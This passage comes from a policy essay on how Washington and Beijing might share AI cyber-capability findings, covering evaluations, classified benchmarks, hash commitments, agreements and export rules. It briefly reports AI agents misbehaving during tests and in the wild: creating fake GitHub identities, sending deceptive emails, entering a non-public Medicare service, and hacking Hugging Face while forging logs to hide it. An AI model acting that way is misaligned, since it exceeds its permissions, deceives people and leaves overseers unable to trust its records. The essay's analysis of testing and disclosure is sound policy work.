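A Chinese official who read AISI's results would learn that AI can take over a fairly well-defended network without help. That might persuade Beijing to spend more on its own hacking models. It might also persuade Chinese companies to improve their defences, as the NCSC asked British organisations to do.

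At $168 per successful attack, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attacks on networks like this one. The median cost fell by 61% between the two Astra models. An agency could use these figures to decide whether to buy more computing power or hire more hackers, and a small company could use them to see that attackers can now afford to target it.

The method is more sensitive. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the internals of operating systems. A rival could not copy an attack from that description. But a good harness can greatly help someone with a weaker model. The American defence contractor Booz Allen asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. If that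 result holds more widely, the United States would lose more by publishing a good harness than by publishing its best model's score.

Finally, a result can reveal which targets the model broke into. Suppose a model got past a Windows service through a new weakness that also exists in fully updated machines. Naming the service would be almost as bad as reporting an unpatched flaw, because another AI model could search that service for the weakness.

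Testers can avoid this problem by using old flaws. ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Since every flaw already has a patch, publishing a score exposes nobody to a new attack. But the test doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws nobody knows about.

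How much a score reveals also depends on whose model is tested. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, but AISI tested commercial American models, so Britain revealed nothing about GCHQ's own tools. A score for the NSA's adapted copy of Mythos would be much more sensitive, because it would help China judge what the NSA can do to Chinese networks today.

### Four levels of detail

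At minimum, a government could report that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI does this with its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating alone doesn't show which of these it can do. AISI's test provides evidence that it can do the second.

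A government could share test scores instead of exploits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on one set of tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular groups the challenges by difficulty, so its results also help show at which levels Astra improved on Sol.

A test report adds the conditions, time, cost and general approach, as AISI's does. A full transcript would add every command the model ran.

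| Level of detail | What a rival learns | What the sender still protects |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold passed | The model has at least a certain ability | How far above the threshold it is, its costs and its methods |
| Scores | How large the latest improvement was and which tasks remain hard | Costs, methods and working exploits |
| Test report | What an attack costs, how long it takes and what help the model needed | The exact steps and working exploits |
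| Full transcript | How to repeat the attack, including any new exploits | The model itself |

Even threshold reports reveal more as they accumulate. If Washington told Beijing each time an American model crossed a threshold, Chinese analysts could work out how fast American models were improving and compare the dates with their own models' progress.

A bigger problem with threshold reports is that the other side has little reason to believe them. A government might exaggerate its abilities to deter an attack, or understate them to avoid an arms race. Scores and test conditions make a claim easier to check, but only if the other side can use the model.

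China could build a test network and challenge an American model to recover a password that only the Chinese side knew. Success would prove the model's ability without the Americans handing over a transcript. But the Chinese operators could record the attack on their own network and learn the method. If the Americans ran the network on their own computers instead, they could read the password straight from the machine's memory, so the result would prove nothing. A third country could host the test, but both governments would have to trust it.

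Findings about what went wrong in a test can avoid most of these problems. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber tests in July. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and is now adding network controls. A Chinese laboratory planning similar tests could use that warning, and sharing it would not require anyone to give up an exploit.

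### The classified American benchmark

The American government's main new system for measuring AI hacking is secret. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to develop a classified benchmarking process. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

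The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security share the work, with the Pentagon acting through the NSA's director. The director alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Officials may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 does not provide for sharing them with the public or another country.

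The same section set up a voluntary framework through which a developer can offer early access and ask whether its model is covered. The government must protect the developer's secrets, and the two choose the trusted partners together. The order bars using any of this as a compulsory licence. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of early access rather than 30.

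### The case for keeping it secret

Hickok (2026) criticizes the arrangement in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but gives the main argument for it, which is that adversaries who knew what was in the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

Keeping test questions secret also makes scores harder to inflate. Developers who have the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score will then overstate its ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found signs of a similar problem outside cyber security. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On a private programming test that could not have been in its training data, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus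 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The NSA might have a further reason for secrecy. If the benchmark tests whether AI can rediscover flaws that the agency is keeping secret, even a list of its tasks would expose some of those flaws. No public evidence shows whether the benchmark includes any.

All these arguments for secrecy are stronger for the test questions than for the scores. CAISI kept its programming test private but still published each model's results. The NSA could likewise publish a single overall score, or just the names of the models that crossed the threshold, without revealing the questions. The threshold itself is harder to publish safely, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the label.

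### The case against

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can opt out of early access but not out of the NSA's judgement. A developer also can't properly contest a decision without seeing the test behind it.

Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Security staff at hospitals and power companies may not learn how dangerous a new model is, even though they must defend against people who use it. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify an AI system.

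The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the 30-day window is meant to let agencies probe models for offensive and defensive uses. The agency that labels a model dangerous may therefore also want to use it for hacking. Its judgement may still be sound, but the NSA has a reason to say little about what the best models can do. An American official who wanted to discuss a result with Beijing would first have to get it declassified.

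The Congressional Research Service adds that because participation is voluntary, the government could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part.

### What came out after the August deadline

Officials had to finish the framework by 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. The Next Web reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but a White House official said that did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft.

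The first details leaked after officials briefed AI companies on 4 August. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define those terms. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies would review them in secure facilities that log who has access.

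Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which would leave out the Chinese models that most worry Washington. The government can test those without permission, so their developers' cooperation matters less. But American companies that release open-weight models don't know whether they can submit them or whether customers will come to prefer "government-approved" rivals.

The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the rules won't protect the public if only technology companies can read them. Representative Lori Trahan argued that a civilian agency should do the work in public.

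### What the United States had already published

CAISI had been much more open a few weeks earlier. On 17 July it released its study of GLM-5.2, along with scores for American models (CAISI, 2026), although Hickok had written in June that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Mosk took the exploit-writing scores for Mythos and GLM-5.2 from this study. Two other American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked between those two models on the same test, ExploitBench, with 40.7% and 38.1%. On a separate set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles that CAISI used, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, Mythos 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%. CAISI turned off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. So the US government published fairly detailed results for one of the country's strongest hacking models weeks before it declined to publish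 the framework.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without China's help by downloading the model and running it on its own cloud servers. Chinese officials cannot do the same with Mythos because Anthropic does not release its weights. Beijing therefore depends more on what Americans and their allies publish, and would gain more from an exchange of test results on commercial models.

Britain's AISI has also tested Chinese models. The four-to-seven-month gap that Mosk cites comes from its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far through a simulated company network as a Claude model from seven months earlier. A full run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Claude. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, didn't get as far but cost only $1.19. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warns that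 the newer gap may not last, because it had not yet seen whether open-weight models could match Mythos's big improvement in April.

### Scores from Chinese companies

CAISI noted that Z.ai had not reported any cyber scores for GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai reported them for its next model, on a page that compares *GLM-5.3* (2026) with American models on three hacking tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
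|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (exploits for V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved with a six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 slightly beat the American models on CyberGym but was well behind them at writing exploits. The CyberGym lead is also weak evidence of skill at finding new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, they found 759 crashes, from which human review confirmed only nine zero-days.

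Z.ai ran its own tests, so it could have chosen flattering conditions. But it described those conditions in detail, including the time limits, the websites the model could reach and the harness, which was Anthropic's Claude Code. Its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 is also only three points above CAISI's, although the two used slightly different methods. That is some reason to take the GLM-5.3 scores seriously.

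Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to work on safety and first gave access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It also opened a website that listed 2,436 flaws its models had found, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). noze counted 53 that Z.ai had disclosed and 2,383 still under embargo. Z.ai evidently thought the 2021 rules allowed it to publish its scores and totals, but outsiders can't tell from these whether it has shared the embargoed flaws with the Chinese state.

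Another Beijing company, Moonshot, published evidence of a hacking capability it chose not to release. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot released the weights of the lower-scoring version on 4 November, so outsiders can check that score but not the higher one. The higher score matters more to a foreign government, because it suggests that Moonshot, or a Chinese agency with the same training methods, could build a better hacking model than the public one. Someone could also train the missing knowledge back into the released weights. A public model's score is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what its country can do.

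All these figures come from companies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in July 2025 that no model it had tested crossed its early-warning line for cyber attacks. That result shows only that the models stayed below a threshold, and it predates Mythos by nine months. China's ministries are not known to have published a comparison like CAISI's or said whether they have a secret benchmark like the NSA's. Chinese companies already publish detailed scores, so Beijing could mainly add information about how good the state's own hacking systems are, which is also what it has most reason to hide.

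### How a hash can prove a finding later

A government may want to keep a finding secret now but be able to prove later that it had it. Anthropic's hashes do this for flaws in open-source software. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* explains the technique, which works as follows:

1. The finder writes down the flaw in detail, often with a working exploit.
2. It runs the text through a public formula, the hash function, to get a short string.
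3. It publishes the string and keeps the text private.
4. It tells the vendor and waits for a patch.
5. It publishes the text. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the original string.

Attackers can't work out the text from the string. Changing a single comma in the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find another text that gives the same string, so the finder can't substitute a different text later.

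Anthropic published 14 such hashes when it launched Mythos in April. On its current list, the entry for a flaw it has not yet reported shows only the hash and a "date committed". Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared on the list. An outsider can therefore be sure only that the finding existed by the day the hash became public. To prove that it had a finding by a certain date, a government using this method would need to send the hash to the other side on that date, or publish it then in a place where the government couldn't alter it.

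A hash also doesn't show that a finding is real. Anthropic could hash a mistaken report or an unrelated document, and nobody would know until it published the text.

### Hashing a test score

The same method could work for capability findings, but a score is much easier to guess than a description of a flaw. Suppose the NSA published a hash of the sentence "Our model scored 57.2% on ExploitBench." Chinese analysts could hash the same sentence with every score from 0.0% to 100.0%, which is only 1,001 possibilities, and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string r to the message m before hashing:

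published string = H(m + r).

The analysts would then have to guess r as well. If r were 256 random bits, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. The NSA would reveal m and r together when it was ready.

An agency could use this to report a score after a delay, for example by hashing a result in January and revealing it in July. By then, a Chinese open-weight model might have reached a similar level. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap suggests that a delay of about six months would remove much of the sensitivity. The other side would learn the score too late to prepare for that model, but it could check whether the sender's earlier, vaguer warnings had been honest.

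The sender could still cheat by publishing two hashes, one for a high score and one for a low score, and later revealing whichever score suited it. The governments would need to agree on one hash per test and on what would happen if the sender refused to reveal the text.

Hashes would be less useful for finding out whether both countries are keeping the same flaw. American and Chinese analysts would describe it in different words and get different hashes. They could agree on a standard format, such as the product's name and the faulty line of code, but then either side could hash every line of a popular program, look for matches with the other's hashes, and find the flaws the other wanted to hide.

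### Why a hash cannot show that nothing is missing

A published hash lets others check the text it was made from, but it doesn't show whether other texts were withheld. If the NSA's AI found 100 flaws, the agency could publish hashes for 90, report those 90 to vendors and later reveal their texts. Each text would match its hash, and China would have no sign of the other ten flaws.

The agency could publish hashes for all 100 flaws, but ten of the hashes would stay unexplained for years. China would reasonably conclude that the agency was keeping about ten flaws. The agency could disguise the total by adding hashes of meaningless text, but the list would then no longer reliably show how many flaws it had found.

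Hashing the complete record of every search would not solve the problem either. The agency could run another copy of the model on computers the other side didn't know about and leave those searches out of the record.

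## What Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither promised to share software flaws, exploits or test scores. Related promises they made in 2015 had little lasting effect.

### Two promises from 2015

In mid-2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under one of them, states should "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. That December the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the group's report.

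The norm is weaker than it sounds because it does not mention flaws that governments themselves hold. A state can encourage researchers to report flaws while its own agencies keep others secret. The sharing provision also covers only existing remedies, so it leaves out flaws that nobody has patched. Both governments can claim to comply, Washington by pointing to the VEP and Beijing by pointing to the 2021 rules.

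UN members reaffirmed the norm in 2021. A second expert group, again with American and Chinese members, suggested that states consider adopting rules for handling flaws and limiting the trade in them. But no UN body checks whether states comply, and neither country is known to have disclosed a secret flaw because of the norm.

Presidents Obama and Xi reached a separate agreement on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies compete. They did not promise to stop ordinary spying, so both governments could still keep software flaws secret for that purpose. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to discuss cybercrime and have a hotline for requests that ran into problems.

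Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration moved the subject into a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and apparently not again. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer company networks, but said the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, by then back at the NSA, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China denied stealing trade secrets.

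The two countries have already tried a cyber hotline and a promise to answer each other's requests. Both fell out of use within a few years, although neither government formally withdrew from the agreement.

### The May summit and non-state actors

Government talks on AI had also gone badly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then stopped holding formal talks on AI risks.

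Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue but did not say what it would cover, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement.

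Although the two governments hack each other, they can discuss criminals and terrorists fairly easily, because officials can talk about keeping a model away from a criminal gang without revealing any software flaw. But American and Chinese companies release their best models very differently. Anthropic and the US government restrict who can use Mythos, whereas Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights that anyone can download, including criminals. Keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would therefore require the Chinese companies to change much more than the American ones.

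In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warn against using the talks to push China away from open models. They expect Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and they note that the US government itself encourages open models. If they are right, the two countries could easily agree on the May goal mainly because nobody had said what it would require.

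### American ideas before the September summit

In early September, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cited an unnamed source who said Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring attacks directed by AI. The source said American officials had also raised the idea of asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

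Joint monitoring would mainly produce incident reports, with details such as the internet addresses attackers used and the files they left behind. An agency could share these fairly safely if the attackers were criminals, but it would be more reluctant if the same sensors also tracked Chinese state hackers.

The laboratories have different information, because they can often see what customers ask their models to do. If OpenAI closed an account that was using its model to break into banks, it could tell Z.ai how the customer worked, and Z.ai could look for the same behaviour among its own customers. OpenAI would not need to share a software flaw unless the model had found a new one. However, this would not work with an open-weight model running on the criminal's own computers, because its maker cannot see what the criminal does with it.

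Neither idea appears in the wording on AI that the governments published later that month.

The story also said the AI talks might take place in mid-September, although a White House official denied that any were planned. *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026) reports only that China's foreign ministry said the two sides were in communication. On 20 September, economic officials from both countries discussed creating a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place as part of the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

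Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States because it grew out of trade talks. Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part, since the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. The Treasury also runs Gold Eagle, so the department leading the talks with China is responsible for a growing store of unpatched flaws that China's intelligence services would like to read. This gives the NSA and the Pentagon a reason to watch closely what Treasury officials say.

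### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
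| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The difference in names probably matters less than it seems. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". However, researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could argue that the model involved did not qualify.

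An agreement to "exchange views" does not oblige either side to share any particular information. The dialogue could cover capability findings, and the channel could carry incident reports, but neither government mentioned flaws, exploits or search methods, or defined "incident".

Two cases from 2026 show how much depends on the definition. OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. In July nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide their activity. Washington might report only the second case because it considers the first too minor, or it might report neither because no Chinese organisation was a victim. The September texts would allow either decision.

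The militaries may also get their own crisis channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) says they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If AI agents attacked a power grid, it is not clear whether officials would use the AI channel, the military one or both.

### No announced session in November

On 10 November Bessent described US goals for the next round. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents. This went further than the September texts, and China's public summary did not list these subjects.

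A week later the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a report, or what should happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and does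 not say what the guardrails are, so its report is weak evidence of a new commitment, particularly since Xi's government did not mention one.

Neither government appears to have announced a November session of the dialogue or published results from one. Officials may have held it quietly in Shenzhen, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade board had met by video on 13 November. The ministry's silence about AI suggests that there was no comparable session, or at least nothing that both sides wanted to announce. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

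### What the law allows companies to send

Companies and independent researchers find most of the flaws, and the laws of both countries limit what they can send abroad.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of certain hacking tools under a rule it finalised in May 2022. The rule covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver exploits, and technical knowledge needed to develop them. A provision called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send many of these items abroad without applying for a licence. It does not cover Chinese government recipients, which BIS defines to include organisations that the government partly owns or operates.

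BIS makes two exceptions to its export controls for people trying to get a flaw fixed. First, they can share controlled technical knowledge with the people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair. Second, a company can send controlled software to a private Chinese recipient without a licence if the purpose is to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. The second exception does not cover the Chinese government.

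An American company can therefore normally tell Alibaba about a flaw in Alibaba's product. It can probably also send MIIT a plain description of a flaw, because that is not usually a hacking tool. But it needs a licence to include software for delivering an exploit. It might also need one to share a harness built specially to make an AI model write exploits, since the harness could count as software designed to generate them. So the American rule is strictest for exploits and search methods, which intelligence agencies would also most want to protect.

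*US-China Tech*, by the law firm Linklaters, reads the rule more strictly and says that a company needs a licence before telling a partner linked to the Chinese government about any flaw in its own products. That reading seems too broad, given the first exception, but a cautious company might follow it. Microsoft warned that the requirement would "chill collaboration" because exporters would have to check each recipient's links to a government. BIS refused to remove the requirement, citing national security and foreign policy.

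Linklaters also points to a conflict between export licensing and China's two-day reporting deadline. It thinks the 2021 rules cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, though apparently not companies registered abroad. A subsidiary in Shanghai that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to MIIT within two days, but an export licence can take weeks. The subsidiary can probably avoid the conflict by sending only the description that Article 7 requires, without exploit tools. If the report included controlled material, the subsidiary would have to break one country's rules or the other's.

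China's ban on foreign disclosure also exempts the vendor, so both countries mostly let people report flaws to the vendor but restrict what they can share with a foreign government. Public information is much easier to share under both sets of rules.

These limits would weaken any scheme in which laboratories shared information to prevent attacks. Suppose Z.ai's model finds criminals exploiting an unpatched flaw in Linux. Z.ai could tell the Linux maintainers, and it could tell OpenAI which addresses the criminals were using, as long as those details did not reveal the flaw. It could not explain the flaw to OpenAI unless the Chinese government created an exception. OpenAI would also need to be careful about sending exploit tools to Z.ai.

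### Four proposals

Researchers at four American institutions have suggested how to make the new arrangements useful. None proposes that the governments swap secret flaws.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants officials to start with how to test models for extreme risks. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. For a hacking test, the two sides could compare how long they let a model try, whether they switch off its safeguards and whether human defenders take part. They would be sharing the methods behind capability findings rather than the findings themselves, so an agency guarding exploits would have little reason to object.

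It would object if the Americans explained their best harness. Singer anticipates such problems, and would bar each side from explaining how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data or sharing specialist knowledge it has fed into models in areas such as biology. He also wants American officials to work closely with AI companies to avoid revealing secrets by accident. For hacking tests, they would also need the NSA's advice, since a company may not know that the agency uses a technique the company considers routine.

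At Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side bargains. The experts would discuss testing and ways to reduce risks, and might promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent events. They would share capability findings and a few incident reports, without tying safety to export controls or to Chinese access to American models.

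An agency could accept this arrangement because it could always decline to share something, but that also means the most important information might never be shared. MacCarthy and Schonander tolerate this limit because they think trust has to come first. They consider it too early to negotiate limits on models, which the former official Chris McGuire has suggested, or red lines for AI-enabled hacking, which the analyst Paul Triolo favours. Their proposal that experts discuss how to harden systems against attack could still make an agency uneasy, because better Chinese defences would make American spying more difficult. But much of the advice on hardening systems is already public, so the agency would probably gain little by blocking the discussion.

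The Asia Society is more concerned with who would do the talking. In its view, expertise in testing models and the authority to make decisions often belong to different people. CAISI has the most testing expertise of any US civilian body but cannot decide when a model is released. China has not clearly put anyone in charge of judging the risks of advanced models. The Asia Society therefore expects one to two years of work on several layers of contact, with technical bodies comparing evaluations and more senior officials overseeing them.

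Under this plan, the two governments would mainly share capability findings, and the Asia Society suggests leaving the NSA out of the early rounds. That would make the meetings easier, but the NSA would still control the classified benchmark. CAISI could discuss its published scores without the NSA's permission, though Beijing can already read those. American agencies would also worry about MIIT, a natural participant, because flaw reports sent to it can probably reach the MSS.

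The Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be an easier place to start than hacking. Neither government wants dangerous biological or nuclear capabilities to spread, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. But starting there would not get any of the five kinds of cyber finding shared, so an agency that keeps exploits secret would welcome it.

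The fourth proposal, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concerns incident reports. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials could build that habit with test messages and reports of minor accidents. If the channel had existed in June, the Americans could have practised by reporting the Medicare case without revealing anything sensitive. An agency would object only if a report exposed a flaw or showed how the agency had detected the attack.

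Chinese scholars have suggested similar subjects. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University favours technical exchanges on evaluation, practice scenarios and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include red-teaming and incident reports, but says China would not accept rules that the United States defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The proposals overlap enough for an agenda on testing and accidents, but there is no similar agreement on what to do when an accident involves a flaw that one government has been hiding.

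### An attack through a secret flaw

Suppose an American agency has been using a flaw in a popular mail server for two years. Criminals then find the same flaw and use several hundred AI agents, running on an American model, to break into hospitals in the United States and China. The agency recognises the flaw within hours, but the vendor and the hospitals do not yet know how the agents are getting in.

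Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report serious incidents involving its own models, so Washington would be expected to send the alert. If the criminals had instead downloaded a Chinese model and run it on rented servers, Beijing would be expected to send it, though Chinese officials might not know about the attack and would not know about the flaw. Under Bessent's description, the government whose companies made the model should report the incident, even if the other government has the information defenders need.

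With an American model, Washington would have several options.

| What Washington tells Beijing | How it helps | What it could cost the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals are responsible, not the US government | Makes retaliation less likely | Very little |
| The agents' addresses and the files they leave behind | Hospitals can block the agents and look for intruders | Analysts may work out the flaw from the traffic |
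| Advice to disconnect the mail server | Protects hospitals until a patch is ready | Chinese researchers can search that product for the flaw with AI |
| Full details of the flaw | Chinese engineers can write their own fix | The exploit, and possibly the discovery of past break-ins |

The channel may be most valuable for sending the first message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The danger would be greater here because Chinese analysts might recognise the exploit from earlier American operations. Beijing would have good reason to doubt a denial, since Washington would also deny a real attack. Washington could make its message more believable by having the model's developer cut off the agents and by sharing evidence about who had controlled them.

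A quick warning about the flaw would protect more hospitals but could reveal that the agency already knew about it. Suppose the agents start in ten networks and the number doubles every 12 hours. If outside researchers need four days to identify the flaw, the agents will have reached 2,560 networks. If the agency issues the warning after one day and defenders can block the attack immediately, the total stops at 40. But Chinese officials would wonder how the Americans had identified the flaw in one day when outside researchers needed four.

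The agency has less reason to stay silent than before the attack, because a hostile party has already found the flaw. The flaw is also less valuable to keep, because defenders are likely to discover it soon. The VEP's one-day deadline would apply, and the board should normally tell the vendor. The vendor can then warn users in both countries without saying who reported the flaw, which protects the agency better than a detailed message to Beijing would.

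The agency might still want a delay to hide what it had done. Once the flaw is public, Chinese ministries can search their old records for signs that it was used and discover that Americans have been reading their mail. A few days would give the agency time to remove its tools, but would leave hospitals in both countries exposed for longer. The September texts do not prevent such a delay, and the other government probably could not prove it had happened.

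If China had been keeping the flaw, its officials might find it easier to explain what they knew. They could say that a vendor had reported it to MIIT under the two-day rule, even if the MSS had been using it. American officials have no such routine explanation for a flaw the NSA found itself. But China's explanation would work only if the vendor had known about the flaw. If the MSS had found it or received it from one of its contractors, the vendor could deny having reported it.
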